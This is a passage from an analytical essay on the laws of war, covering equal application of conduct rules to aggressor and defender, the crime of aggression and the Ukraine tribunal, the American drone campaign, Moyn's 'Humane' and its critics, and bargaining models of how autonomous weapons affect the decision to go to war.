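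Treating soldiers as murderers simply for fighting on the wrong side would also give them less reason to spare prisoners or surrender. A soldier who may face a life sentence after his first battle cannot make his sentence much worse by shooting prisoners in the second, and if he surrenders, he goes on trial.

Lauterpacht limited the principle that the same rules bind aggressor and defender to the war itself. He thought that afterwards other states could refuse to let the aggressor keep what it had seized and could make it pay compensation.

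Some evidence suggests that people drop restraints against enemies they consider to be in the wrong. Bugnion (2002) notes that older customary limits on war held between peoples who shared a culture and a religion, and that armies often ignored them when fighting outsiders. In *Just War and Unjust Soldiers* (2019), Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino ran a survey experiment in which Americans judged soldiers who behaved identically in just and unjust wars. Many respondents wanted to punish soldiers merely for taking part in an unjust war. About half would let a massacre of women and children go unpunished if the soldiers who committed it had a just cause, which is the licence Lauterpacht feared each side would give itself. The respondents were members of the public judging an imaginary war, and trained soldiers might answer differently.

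### The dispute over Additional Protocol I

North Vietnam openly challenged equal application. During the Vietnam War, it refused prisoner-of-war status to captured American pilots, whom it called war criminals. At the 1974–1977 diplomatic conference in Geneva to supplement the Geneva Conventions, North Vietnamese delegates argued that an aggressor and its victim should not receive the same treatment.

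Few governments would go that far, but many in Africa, Asia and the Soviet bloc proposed to classify wars against colonial domination, alien occupation and racist regimes as international wars. This would let captured guerrillas claim the rights of soldiers instead of facing trial as rebels. Western delegations objected that the proposal revived the doctrine of just war, because the treaty's application would depend on what a movement was fighting for. The conference adopted it as Article 1(4) of Additional Protocol I by 87 votes to 1, with Israel against and 11 states abstaining.

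Under Article 1(4), a party's cause helps to decide whether the treaty applies, but not what it requires. A liberation movement that formally accepts the treaty has the same duties as the government it is fighting. According to the preamble, the treaty does not legitimise aggression, and its rules apply without any "adverse distinction" based on the origin of a war or the causes of the parties. North Vietnam's position therefore failed. But President Reagan cited the compromise on liberation wars when he declined in 1987 to send the treaty to the Senate, and the United States has still not ratified it.

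A few judges have tried to make allowances for the side with the just cause. The Special Court for Sierra Leone tried leaders of a militia that had fought to restore the country's elected government. *Unequal Enforcement of Law* (2019) recounts that Judge Thompson suggested acquitting them because of that aim, and that scholars widely criticised him. The majority convicted two of the leaders in 2007 but counted their cause in their favour and sentenced them to six and eight years. In 2008 the appeals judges ruled that a just cause could not reduce a sentence for war crimes, and raised the terms to fifteen and twenty years.

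### The 1996 nuclear weapons opinion

The International Court of Justice came closest to making the conduct rules depend on why a state is fighting. The UN General Assembly had asked it whether international law permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons in any circumstance. In its 1996 opinion, the court found that using them would "generally" violate the conduct rules, but it said it could not reach a definite conclusion about "an extreme circumstance of self-defence" in which a state's "very survival" was at stake. The judges split seven to seven on the paragraph containing both statements, and the court's president, Mohammed Bedjaoui, broke the tie in its favour.

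Doubt about the facts does not explain why the court mentioned survival. Britain had argued that a state could use a small nuclear weapon against warships on the high seas, or against troops in a thinly populated area, and kill few civilians. The court thought it had too little information to judge this. If that was its only doubt, the conduct rules still apply in full and only the result of applying them is uncertain. But the yield of a warhead and the number of people near its target do not depend on whether the attacker is about to lose the war.

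The alternative is that a state fighting for its survival may break the conduct rules. Judge Rosalyn Higgins, who voted against the paragraph, objected that even the nuclear powers had not asked for this exception. They had accepted that any use of nuclear weapons must comply with both the rules on going to war and the rules on conduct.

This second reading would also end equal application, since only the defender has a right of self-defence. In practice the aggressor would claim that right too. Russia's 2014 military doctrine allowed a nuclear response to a conventional attack that threatened the state's existence. In 2024 Russia lowered the threshold to a "critical threat" to sovereignty or territorial integrity, and it counts the Ukrainian regions it has annexed as its own territory.

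No international court appears to have relied on the paragraph to excuse a violation. The harmless reading also fits better with the rest of the opinion, in which the judges insisted that both bodies of law apply. But a state close to defeat could still use the wording to justify releasing autonomous weapons whose effects it cannot predict.

### Whether soldiers on both sides are moral equals

Lawyers defend applying the same rules to both sides mainly by its consequences. Philosophers also dispute whether it is fair. Michael Walzer argued in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) that soldiers on both sides have an equal right to kill, because each threatens the other and so loses the right not to be attacked. He also argued that the crime of starting a war belongs to the leaders, because soldiers rarely choose their wars. Governments conscript them, mislead them about the cause and punish them if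 they refuse.

Jeff McMahan rejects this in *Killing in War* (2009). A guard who draws his gun on a bank robber is a threat to the robber, but the robber does not gain a right to shoot him in self-defence. McMahan argues that people are liable to attack if they are morally responsible for an *unjustified* threat. Soldiers defending their country against invasion pose a justified threat, so an invader who kills them wrongs them, however closely he follows the rules. Fear and ignorance may reduce his blame, but they do not make the killing permissible. McMahan also objects to applying the proportionality rule equally to both sides, because civilian deaths can only be proportionate to some good, and victory in an unjust war is not a good.

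McMahan thinks soldiers on the just and unjust sides of a war are morally unequal. He still thinks the law should treat them equally for now, and not try every invading soldier, because almost all soldiers believe their cause is just and would claim any extra rights the law gave the just side. He would also like an impartial court to rule on whether wars are legal, so that soldiers have better evidence about the wars they fight in.

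Henry Shue, in *Do We Need a 'Morality of War'?* (2008), denies that there are two standards. Rules for war have to guide people who all believe they are in the right, may have only seconds to act, and cannot find out how far each enemy soldier is to blame, so they cannot use McMahan's principle. Shue thinks the morality of war consists of the best rules such people could actually follow.

David Rodin suggested a compromise in the collection he and Shue edited that year. The law could take rights away from the aggressor's soldiers without giving the defenders any new ones. This would avoid letting either side kill more freely, but the aggressor's soldiers would still have less reason to surrender or spare prisoners.

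Shue seems right about the battlefield. His argument is weaker for a soldier who has good evidence that a planned war is unjust and several weeks to refuse to take part. McMahan thinks this soldier ought to refuse, and that view is compatible with applying the same rules to both sides. The dispute matters much less for the content of the conduct rules, which both philosophers would leave largely unchanged.

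### Applying the argument to machines

A common objection to autonomous weapons is that they might break the conduct rules. Eggert (2022) argues in *Handle With Care* that weapons that always followed the rules could still kill wrongfully on a massive scale. In her example, Russian soldiers in Ukraine may lawfully kill Ukrainian soldiers, and also civilians as a side effect of a proportionate attack. Eggert calls this morally absurd, since no harm can be proportionate to an unjust goal.

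Eggert still thinks the law is right to permit wrongful killing by human soldiers. They may be acting under duress or believe a lie about the war, and they cannot work out in battle who deserves to be attacked. It would be unfair to forbid them to defend themselves. But a machine feels no duress, believes no lies and has no life to defend. She concludes that the reasons for tolerating such killing by soldiers do not extend to autonomous weapons, so a government cannot justify using one merely by showing that it complies with IHL.

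This argument has a gap, because the machines do not decide anything, as Heller's *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* points out. They carry out targeting rules that people have set, so whenever one kills, a person has decided to kill. That person may be as badly misled about the war as any infantryman. Eggert anticipates the objection and replies that a justification for a law on human conduct does not automatically cover machines. But she does not explain why a deceived officer loses his excuse when he launches a drone instead of firing a rifle. If he is far from the front, he does lose the excuse of immediate danger, but so does an officer who fires a cruise missile from that distance.

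Eggert considers a separate, stricter law for autonomous weapons that would permit harm only to people who are very likely to be morally liable to it. She concedes that this looks "impossibly impracticable". As fallbacks, she proposes restricting autonomous attacks to physical property, or allowing only non-lethal harm to people. These are better because they would bind both sides equally, without requiring agreement on who the aggressor was. But a rule that permits attacks on property would not necessarily protect the people inside it.

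### An autonomous strike on a barracks

Suppose state A invades state B with no legal justification. One of A's officers launches an autonomous drone programmed to recognise a certain type of barracks. The drone finds one of B's bases at night, well behind the front, and kills forty soldiers in their beds. No civilians are nearby.

*The conduct rules permit this strike.* Soldiers are lawful targets even when asleep, unless they are wounded or have surrendered, and a barracks in use is a military objective. Planners expected no civilian harm, so proportionality does not restrict the attack. If A's officers took feasible precautions to verify what the drone would hit, they have met their obligations. B may capture the officer who launched it and hold him until active hostilities end, but it cannot try him for murder, because soldiers have immunity from prosecution for lawful acts of war. Since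 the strike was not a war crime, the drone's manufacturer has not taken part in one.

*The limits on going to war forbid the strike, along with the rest of the invasion.* A has no right of self-defence, so it cannot justify the strike as necessary or proportionate self-defence. A owes B reparation for the harm its invasion causes, which in principle includes the forty deaths. The leaders who planned and ordered the invasion may be guilty of aggression, but they would face one charge for the war as a whole rather than forty charges of murder.

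If B's drone had killed forty of A's soldiers in the same way, the conduct rules would apply identically. Under the law on resort to force, the strike would be lawful as long as B used no more force than it needed to repel the invasion.

Suppose A's drone mistook a school for the barracks. Whether anyone committed a war crime would depend mainly on what people knew and intended. An officer who knew the drone often confused the two might be guilty, but an honest and reasonable mistake is not normally a war crime, whether a machine or a pilot misidentified the target. Heller therefore thinks critics exaggerate the resulting "accountability gap". A would have to compensate B if the attack violated IHL, and it would owe reparation for the invasion in any case.

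None of these results requires new law, but they mean that the families of the forty soldiers depend entirely on the law about starting wars, which is much harder to enforce.

### The crime of aggression

Aggression is a leadership crime. Under the definition that parties to the International Criminal Court (ICC) adopted at Kampala in 2010, only people in a position "effectively to exercise control over or to direct" a state's political or military action can commit it. The act must also be a "manifest violation" of the UN Charter by its character, gravity and scale, which excludes minor or legally doubtful uses of force. Opinio Juris' *The Special Tribunal for the Crime of Aggression against Ukraine and Immunities* (2026) traces the focus on leaders back to Nuremberg's "crime against peace". The Nuremberg tribunals used a somewhat wider test, which covered anyone who could shape or influence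 policy, but they still acquitted generals who had only carried it out.

The leadership clause makes equal application workable. Without it, every invading soldier would be a criminal from the moment he crossed the border. Ukraine shows how this can happen. Zubova (2026), in *How Ukraine prosecutes the crime of aggression*, reports that Ukrainian courts convicted several Russian and Ukrainian nationals of aggression between 2014 and 2022 and later refined the crime to match international law. Two of those convicted, in 2016, were captured Russian soldiers who had no part in planning the war. In 2024 Ukraine's Supreme Court restricted the crime to people with real power over decisions to wage war. The ruling is encouraging for equal application because Ukraine had a strong motive to treat all invaders as criminals, and the General Assembly had already condemned Russia's aggression.

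The ICC can seldom apply the definition of aggression. Siegle explains in *The Special Tribunal for the Crime of Aggression against Ukraine* that, under Article 15bis(5) of its statute, the court cannot try aggression committed by nationals of states that have not joined it, or on those states' territory. It can try war crimes committed on the territory of a state that accepts its jurisdiction, whatever the suspect's nationality. The ICC was therefore able to issue a warrant for Vladimir Putin in 2023 over the deportation of Ukrainian children, but it cannot try him for the invasion. The Security Council could refer the case, but Russia would veto that. The United States, China and India have not joined the court either, so their leaders have the same protection. Several governments tried to close this gap at a conference in July 2025, which ended with an agreement to return to the subject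 in 2029.

### The special tribunal for Ukraine

To get round the ICC's limits, Ukraine and the Council of Europe, the continent's main human rights organisation, signed an agreement on 25 June 2025 to create a special tribunal for aggression against Ukraine. Its jurisdiction comes from Ukraine's right to try crimes committed on its territory. The statute repeats the Kampala leadership clause and rules out high office as a defence.

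Even so, serving leaders keep some protection. The tribunal can try people in their absence, with a right to a retrial. But European Pravda's *Ukrainian President's Office explains how special tribunal on Russian aggression will work* (2025) reports that the tribunal cannot convict the "troika" of president, prime minister and foreign minister in their absence while they remain in office. It could therefore convict Russia's chief of staff, Valery Gerasimov, in his absence, but not Putin while he is president. This may give a leader in his position another reason to stay in power.

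At the end of November 2026 the tribunal had still not begun work. According to the Council of Europe's timeline, 36 countries and the European Union adopted the agreement on its management committee in May. The committee cannot operate until at least 16 participants complete their domestic procedures. The Kyiv Independent's *Parliament backs Ukraine's joining management committee of special tribunal on Russian aggression* reports that Ukraine became the tenth when its parliament voted on 25 November, and that the tribunal should open in The Hague in 2027. UNN's *Zelenskyy signed the law on Ukraine's participation in the governance* reports that President Zelenskyy has since signed the law. Six more participants are still needed. No international court has convicted anyone of aggression since the Tokyo judgment of 1948.

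### Compensation for an illegal war

States can also be held liable for aggression without a criminal trial. The Eritrea–Ethiopia Claims Commission, set up by the two countries after their 1998–2000 war, ruled in 2005 that Eritrea had violated Article 2(4) by attacking the town of Badme. A separate boundary commission had by then placed Badme in Eritrea, but Ethiopia had been governing the town peacefully, and a state may not settle a border dispute by force even if its claim is valid.

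In 2009 the commission awarded Ethiopia about $174 million, roughly half of it for Eritrea's illegal start of the war and the rest for Eritrea's breaches of the conduct rules. Eritrea received about $164 million for Ethiopia's breaches. Eritrea, the aggressor, thus owed only about $10 million more than Ethiopia did. There is no public record that either government paid.

Ethiopia had claimed billions, but the commission refused to make Eritrea pay for everything that followed from the invasion, partly to protect the conduct rules. If an aggressor owed enormous sums for lawful attacks as well as unlawful ones, it would have less reason to keep its attacks lawful. Punishing soldiers raises the same incentive problem. Under the commission's approach, a state owes less for starting a war so that it still has a financial reason to fight lawfully.

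The Security Council did the opposite with Iraq in 1991, holding it liable for all direct losses from its invasion of Kuwait, whether or not a particular act had broken the conduct rules. A UN commission had paid out $52.4 billion by 2022. The Council could do this because Iraq had lost and the Council could take a share of its oil revenue. Ukraine has a register for similar claims, but the fund that would pay them does not yet exist. The register has more than 200,000 claims so far, according to *Новый Нюрнберг с исключениями* in the Ukrainian magazine Фокус.

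### Aggression and the right to life

The Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, has offered another way to account for the soldiers killed in an illegal war. The Covenant forbids "arbitrary" killing. In 1996 the International Court of Justice used the conduct rules to decide which killings in war are arbitrary, and by that test the barracks strike would be acceptable. In General Comment 36, adopted in 2018, the committee agreed that killings in line with IHL are in general not arbitrary, but added that a state whose aggression causes deaths automatically violates the right to life. On this view A has violated the right to life of each of the forty soldiers, even though its officer broke none of the conduct rules.

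This comes close to McMahan's moral position without giving up equal application, because the state commits the violation and the officer keeps his immunity. It also fits *Why Have We Criminalized Aggressive War?* (2017), in which the legal scholar Tom Dannenbaum argues that the central wrong of aggression is unjustified killing, including the killing of soldiers, rather than the infringement of sovereignty. The practical effect has been small so far, because general comments do not bind states and the United States has long denied that the Covenant applies to its actions abroad.

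General Comment 36 also calls on states not to develop or use autonomous weapons unless it has been established that their use conforms with the right to life and other international law. Given the comment's passage on aggression, no such weapon can pass this test when an aggressor uses it. A government reviewing a new drone in peacetime can check how well it distinguishes a barracks from a school, but not what war a future leader will use it in.

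## Drones, autonomous weapons and the cost of starting a war

Critics of armed drones often combine two claims. The first is that governments start more wars when war kills few civilians, because the public objects less. The second is that governments start more wars when they risk few of their own people, because they need less public support. Only the first is a criticism of conduct rules, which exist partly to protect enemy civilians. The second applies to any weapon that keeps soldiers out of danger, whether or not the army using it obeys the law. American strikes on al-Qaeda and its allies since 2001 are the usual example of both claims, and they support the second better than the first.

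### The American drone campaign

The United States carried out its first lethal drone strike in Yemen in 2002, and the CIA began striking targets in Pakistan in 2004. According to the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Obama's covert drone war in numbers* (2017), the United States launched 57 strikes in Pakistan, Somalia and Yemen under George W. Bush and 563 under Barack Obama, most of them with drones. The Bureau estimated that the strikes under Obama killed between 384 and 807 civilians. Strikes in Pakistan peaked at 128 in 2010 and fell to three in 2016, when there were 38 in Yemen and 14 in Somalia. These figures exclude the main battlefields, such as Iraq and Syria, where the American-led coalition carried out 13,501 strikes between August 2014 and January 2017.

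Congress authorised the campaign a week after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The law lets the president use force against those responsible and those who sheltered them, with no end date or geographical limit. Successive administrations read it as also covering "associated forces". Al-Shabaab, the Somali Islamist group, did not exist in 2001, but in November 2016 the Obama administration designated it an associated force and so considered all its members lawful targets.

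The United States justified its drone strikes under the UN Charter as self-defence and, in some countries, relied on the local government's consent. Without consent, it claimed a right to strike if the government was unable or unwilling to deal with the threat. Many lawyers reject this argument, but neither a court nor the Security Council stopped the campaign, and the legal limits on going to war did little to restrain it.

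### The rules for strikes

In May 2013 the Obama White House published *U.S. Policy Standards and Procedures for the Use of Force*, a summary of its rules for strikes outside "areas of active hostilities", which in 2016 meant outside Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria. Some of the rules restricted the decision to use force at all. The target had to pose a "continuing, imminent threat" to Americans, capture had to be infeasible, and the local government had to be unable or unwilling to act. Other rules restricted how a strike was carried out. Officials needed near certainty that the target was present and that no non-combatant would be hurt. The requirement about non-combatants is stricter than the law's proportionality rule, which permits some civilian deaths if they are not excessive.

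The conditions on using force were looser than they sound. An imminent attack is normally one about to happen, but a threat that is also "continuing" can last for years. The president kept the power to act outside the rules in extraordinary circumstances, and the internal version, the White House's *Presidential Policy Guidance*, applies that exception to both near-certainty requirements. The rules were also only policy, so a later president could change them without anyone's approval.

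Whether American forces kept to the rule on civilians depends on whose count is used. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the American intelligence agencies, published the official figures in its *Summary of Information Regarding U.S. Counterterrorism Strikes Outside Areas of Active Hostilities* (2016). It reported 473 strikes and 64 to 116 non-combatant deaths from 2009 to 2015, or one death for every four to seven strikes. The Bureau's range for the same years is 380 to 801 deaths. Officials attributed such gaps to their better intelligence and to false reports that terrorist groups spread in local media.

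A footnote to the official summary suggests a further reason, since it excludes from the non-combatants anyone "targetable in the exercise of U.S. national self-defense". Self-defence is an argument about the right to use force, but here it also helps determine who counts as a civilian. The more broadly a government defines self-defence, the fewer civilians it reports killing. In the same document, the government counts people of unclear status as non-combatants and denies that officials treat every man of military age near a target as a combatant. Even so, a loose limit on resort to force can directly weaken a conduct rule, because recorded compliance can improve while the strikes stay the same.

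### Moyn, Tolstoy and humane war

Samuel Moyn, a historian and law professor at Yale, argues in *Humane* (2021) that efforts to make American war less cruel helped make it endless. He takes the idea from Leo Tolstoy. In *War and Peace*, Prince Andrei says on the eve of the battle of Borodino that armies should take no prisoners, because without chivalry people would fight only for something worth certain death. Moyn told the Center on National Security (2021) that the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz also thought intense war left everyone better off than humane war.

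Tolstoy later became a pacifist and no longer wanted war to be brutal, but he still worried about making it humane. Publishers Weekly's review of *Humane* quotes Moyn's summary of that worry, that humane war could "break out more often or drag on endlessly".

Moyn thinks the United States was the first country where this danger became real, and he describes how it happened in *Samuel Moyn on the US' Attempt to Humanise its Imperial Burden*, an interview with the historian Ferenc Laczo. Opponents of the Vietnam War, such as Bertrand Russell, mainly attacked it as illegal aggression. After the My Lai massacre and defeat in Vietnam, the American military began to take the conduct rules seriously. In the Gulf War of 1990–91, its lawyers helped to choose targets, and Human Rights Watch, which had decided not to judge whether wars were legal, monitored an international war for the first time. After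 2001 the main public argument was about torture and detention, and Obama promised humane conduct while extending the war on terror to more places.

Moyn makes a more modest causal claim than his critics sometimes suggest. In the Ralph Bunche Institute's *Do Humane Wars Lead to Forever Wars?*, he uses the word "legitimation" and rejects "distraction", because "distraction" implies that people who campaigned against torture would otherwise have campaigned against the war, which he thinks is very hard to prove. Obama made humane conduct central to his Nobel lecture and his 2013 speech on drones, and Moyn infers that Obama hoped it would persuade the public to accept the war. Moyn calls this kind of legitimation a risk of humane war, and he told Laczo that it "may happen sometimes and may not". He doesn't want people to stop trying to make war less brutal.

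This evidence shows Obama's intent, but not whether he succeeded. In the 2013 speech, *The Future of our Fight against Terrorism*, he was answering critics of the strikes. PBS NewsHour's *Obama Defends Drone Strikes But Says No Cure-All* (2013) reported that he called the strikes legal and effective but admitted that the civilian deaths haunted him. Rules on the conduct of war may have helped create the opposition he was answering.

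### Three replies to Moyn

The historian Jackson Lears, who admires Moyn's book, made the most damaging objection in the New York Review of Books (2022). He accepts that public debate about peace declined as debate about humane war grew, but says Moyn does not show how one led to the other. Campaigners restored the taboo on torture, and Moyn does not explain why this should have prevented a taboo on the war itself. The lawyer Michael Ratner, whom Moyn criticises for turning from opposing the war to opposing its abuses, had opposed the Gulf War and the bombing of Serbia outright. Lears suggests Ratner was doing what he could in a bad position after 2001.

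Lears also complains that Moyn hardly mentions the companies and lobbyists who profit from war. Moyn reports that more than 80 per cent of American military interventions since 1946 came after 1989. But the Soviet Union's collapse in those years removed the one rival that could have made intervention very dangerous, which explains the increase at least as well as a change in the law on conduct does.

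Priya Satia, a historian of the British Empire, thinks Moyn is wrong about why drones worked politically. In the History News Network's *Not Humane, Just Invisible*, she argues that they weakened opposition to war by reducing American casualties and letting officials keep the war secret. She thinks Moyn too readily accepts officials' belief that drones are humane. Her main precedent is Iraq in the 1920s, where Britain used aircraft to control territory without occupying it. Hardly any rules protected people from bombing at the time, so cheap and lasting air campaigns clearly do not depend on humane rules.

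John Fabian Witt, who teaches legal history with Moyn at Yale, agrees that it is new for lawyers to check targets and limit civilian deaths so closely, but argues that law has for centuries helped powerful states use force. In Just Security's *Oh, the Humanity*, he points out that seventeenth-century armies adopted codes protecting civilians partly because pillage wasted soldiers' effort. When the European powers banned privateering in 1856, they deprived weaker navies of a useful weapon. On this view, strong states accept humane rules that suit them, and with precision weapons, sparing civilians now suits them too. Witt adds that surveys of Americans show strong support for killing large numbers of enemy civilians to avoid American military deaths. If so, a government that wants support for a war has more to gain from protecting its own soldiers than from protecting foreign civilians.

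### Somalia after the rules were loosened

Strikes in Somalia increased when presidents loosened the rules on protecting civilians. This is rough evidence against the view that such rules make strikes politically easier, since loosening them should then have led to fewer strikes.

In 2017, Donald Trump replaced Obama's rules with a version that allowed strikes on groups engaged in "ongoing hostilities" with the United States, even without an imminent threat (Trump administration, 2017). It still required near certainty that non-combatants would be safe. However, Oladipo (2026) writes in *Why US airstrikes in Somalia are reaching record levels under Trump* that in 2017 the Pentagon also lowered the standard of certainty about civilian casualties. Both accounts may be correct, because Washington classifies much of Somalia as an area of active hostilities, where looser standards can apply.

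Joe Biden's administration required White House approval for strikes outside recognised war zones. According to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Quietly Oversees Record-Breaking 58 Bombing Strikes In Somalia* (2026), Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth lifted that requirement soon after Trump returned to office in January 2025, and a military spokeswoman confirmed that strikes rose as a result. The Long War Journal's *US refocuses air campaign in Somalia on Shabaab* (2026) counts 48 strikes in Biden's four years and at least 207 in Trump's second term by July 2026.

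The Long War Journal gives other reasons. American aircraft supported a large offensive against Islamic State in the Puntland region in 2025, and al-Shabaab has retaken much of the territory it had lost. The rules are still a likely cause, though not the only one, because the biggest change in 2025 was to the authority to decide on a strike. An internal limit on resort to force seems to have kept the number of strikes down while it lasted.

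The growing secrecy also fits Satia's account better than Moyn's. In 2025 U.S. Africa Command stopped publishing estimates of how many people its strikes killed. *Is the U.S. Conducting Air Strikes Against Al Qaeda in Yemen?* (Sterman, 2026) discusses reports of new drone strikes there, which officials deny. A government that publishes no casualty figures is hardly relying on low ones to win support. It doesn't need to, because airpower puts so few Americans at risk.

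### Why states stopped declaring war

The political scientist Tanisha Fazal thinks a different side effect of conduct rules is that governments avoid calling their wars wars. The Toynbee Prize Foundation's *The Human Condition and the Laws of War* (2018), an interview with her, reports that states formally declared half of their wars against each other until the late 1940s. Such declarations have since almost disappeared. The Monkey Cage's *Why States No Longer Declare War* (2013) quotes her explanation that the growth of humanitarian law created "disincentives" to declare war. A government that declares war admits that all the conduct rules apply. If it announces a police action or a counterterrorism operation instead, it can at least argue about whether they do.

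Legally, states should not be able to avoid the laws of war by leaving a war undeclared, because since 1949 the Geneva Conventions have applied to any armed conflict between states, declared or not. Fazal (2014), in *The Fall and Rise of Peace Treaties*, acknowledges this but thinks states still gain from ambiguity about whether they are at war. Her example is the 1971 war between India and Pakistan, which both sides declared and formally ended with a treaty. India kept more than 90,000 Pakistani prisoners after the fighting, although the Third Geneva Convention required their release. When Pakistan went to the International Court of Justice, India returned to talks within three months and soon settled nearly all the cases. Fazal argues that India gave way because it had already admitted to being at war.

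Her statistics in that article concern peace treaties, which have declined along with declarations of war. In the nineteenth century states ended about three-quarters of their wars with a treaty, but after 1950 only 15 per cent. Pairs of enemies that had ratified many humanitarian treaties (the 75th percentile) were 60 per cent less likely to sign a peace treaty than pairs that had ratified few (the 25th).

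Her example of the Croatian general Ante Gotovina is weaker. She cites his case to show how demanding the law has become, and says judges held that a five per cent error rate in artillery fire made an attack illegal. The trial judges did reason roughly like this in 2011, but the appeal judges rejected their standard the next year and acquitted him.

*Off the Menu* (Irajpanah and Schultz, 2021) offers a rival explanation, that the UN Charter's ban on war ended declarations of war. Under the ban, declaring war suggested extreme aims and made it harder to find allies or limit the fighting. Governments could report self-defence under Article 51 instead. Fazal tested whether UN membership explains the decline in peace treaties and found that it does not. But membership is a poor measure of the ban's influence, because almost every state has joined the UN and the ban also shaped expectations about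 non-members.

The two kinds of law developed together after 1945, which makes their effects hard to separate. Irajpanah and Schultz have the simpler explanation for declarations, since a government has an obvious reason not to announce that it is doing something illegal. Under either explanation, the evidence concerns what states call their wars and does not show that they fight more of them. If Fazal is right, they may even fight fewer, because rules that are burdensome to obey make war less attractive. She told the Toynbee Prize Foundation that she expects to reduce suffering more by improving the conduct rules than by trying to end war.

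### How many more wars would cancel the gain

If conduct rules cut deaths per war by 40 per cent, total deaths would rise only if the number of wars grew by more than 67 per cent, for example from ten to 17.

Nobody has shown that conduct rules have an effect anywhere near that large. In *Wars are becoming less frequent*, Gleditsch and Pickering (2014) examined a claim by the economic historians Mark Harrison and Nikolaus Wolf that wars were becoming more frequent, and concluded that wars between states had become rarer. Their article predates Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine and does not measure drone strikes on armed groups. But if humane rules strongly encouraged war, we would expect some sign of it in the decades when those rules multiplied.

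The drone campaign seems worse by this test. Strikes in Pakistan, Somalia and Yemen rose almost tenfold from Bush to Obama, so deaths per strike would have had to fall by about 90 per cent to keep total deaths level. However, the relevant comparison is with what the government would have done without drones. A strike may have saved many lives if it replaced a ground offensive, but every death was additional if the government would otherwise have done nothing. The Bureau notes that drones suited Obama's aim of fighting al-Qaeda while withdrawing from expensive ground wars, which suggests that both happened, though no one can say in what proportion.

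Deaths are also an incomplete measure of war's harm. Moyn objects to humane war even if it eventually kills nobody, because one state would still be watching and controlling people in another.

### The bargaining model

Lowering the cost of war does not automatically make war more likely. The clearest explanation comes from a model, used by many political scientists, that James Fearon set out in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995).

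Two states dispute a territory worth 1, which they can divide in any proportion. State A would win a war with probability 0.6, and each side would suffer losses worth 0.15 from fighting. If A fights, it expects 0.6 − 0.15 = 0.45, so it prefers any settlement that gives it more than that. State B expects 0.4 − 0.15 = 0.25 and would therefore give A up to 0.75 to avoid war. Any division that gives A between 0.45 and 0.75 leaves both better off than fighting.

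Now suppose A acquires autonomous weapons that reduce its cost of fighting to 0.05. Fighting is then worth 0.55 to A, so both governments still prefer any settlement between 0.55 and 0.75 to war, though this range is narrower than before. If both know these numbers and trust each other to keep a bargain, they should settle, but A can probably use the threat of war to extort better terms than before.

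*A lower cost of war can lead to war if one side misjudges the odds.* Suppose B thinks that A has only a 0.35 chance of winning. B will concede at most 0.35 + 0.15 = 0.50. When war cost A 0.15, the two could agree on a share between 0.45 and 0.50. Once it costs A only 0.05, A insists on at least 0.55, which B refuses. In general, no settlement exists if A's estimate of its chance of winning exceeds B's estimate of that chance by more than the combined cost of war. In this example, the weapons cut the largest gap that still allows a settlement from 0.30 to 0.20.

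B may also misjudge A's costs. Suppose B has to make a final offer without knowing whether A has the new weapons. An offer of 0.55 satisfies A either way and leaves B with 0.45. An offer of 0.45 leaves B with 0.55 if A lacks the weapons, but leads to a war worth only 0.25 to B if A has them. If the probability that A has them is *q*, the low offer is worth 0.55 − 0.30*q* to B, so B will rationally risk war if it thinks *q* is below one third. A could claim to have the weapons, but it would have a reason to do so even if it lacked them, and a real demonstration might help B find a defence.

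*Governments may also fail to reach a deal because they cannot commit to keeping it.* Suppose both agree that A's chance of winning a war is 0.6 today, but B will copy the weapons within a few years and reduce it to 0.35. B would then concede no more than 0.50 and would reopen any deal that gave A more. If A cares mainly about the long run, it can accept 0.50 when war would bring it 0.45, but not when it can fight now and expect 0.55. Its temporary advantage therefore gives it a reason to attack early.

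Autonomous weapons may make misjudgement more common as well as more dangerous. A government can use satellite photographs to count its enemy's tanks, but not to judge how well the enemy's targeting software works. Cheap drones could also help defenders, as they have helped Ukraine. If drones cut both sides' costs to 0.05 and A's chance of winning to 0.5, possible settlements lie between 0.45 and 0.55. A's terms are no better than in the original example, but an error of more than 0.10 is now enough to prevent a deal.

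"Cost" in this model includes anything that makes war unattractive to the government, such as sanctions or an angry public. If an enforced limit on going to war added 0.10 to A's costs, A's minimum demand would fall from 0.55 back to 0.45. Such limits therefore matter more as weapons remove the other costs of attacking.

Conduct rules could raise the cost of war, if Fazal is right about the expense of obeying them, or lower its political cost, if Moyn is right. The model does not show which effect is larger. It also fits a dispute between states better than a campaign against al-Shabaab, because Washington is not trying to divide anything with the group.

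### Experiments on drones and the use of force

Survey experiments can test the political part of the argument. Researchers describe the same military operation to randomly chosen groups, change one detail and compare how many people support it. *Drones and Support for the Use of Force* (2018), by James Igoe Walsh and Marcus Schulzke, reports experiments of this kind in which American respondents' support was somewhat higher for drone strikes than for sending ground troops. This is consistent with the claim that war is more popular when it endangers fewer of a country's own people. But a government without drones could often use piloted aircraft or cruise missiles, which also put few of its people in danger, so the effect of drones alone is probably smaller than the comparison with ground troops suggests.

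In *International Law, Military Effectiveness, and Public Support for Drone Strikes* (2016), Sarah Kreps and Geoffrey Wallace found that Americans who read that the strikes broke international law supported them less. This legal criticism had a larger effect than arguments about whether the strikes worked. The result poses a problem for both sides of the debate about *Humane*. If legal criticism reduces support, a president can gain by convincing people that his strikes are lawful, as Moyn suspects. But conduct rules also give opponents an effective argument that they would not have without the rules.

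There is less evidence about autonomous weapons, and most experiments have asked whether people approve of the weapons rather than whether they would support starting a war with them. Michael Horowitz found in *Public Opinion and the Politics of the Killer Robots Debate* (2016) that Americans became much more willing to use such weapons to protect American troops. People who dislike a weapon in the abstract may therefore accept it in a crisis, but wanting to protect soldiers who are already at war does not mean they would support starting one.

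Surveys also leave out what happens after the first incident. Erik Lin-Greenberg studied this with wargames in *Wargame of Drones* (2022). He gave teams of military officers the same crisis, in which an opponent shot down one of their aircraft, but varied whether the aircraft was crewed or a drone. The teams that lost a drone chose milder responses. With no dead or captured crew, they had less reason to retaliate.

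In a similar incident in June 2019, Iran shot down an American surveillance drone. Trump approved air strikes in response, then called them off. He said they would have killed about 150 people, which was out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. He would very likely have gone ahead if Iran had killed an American crew.

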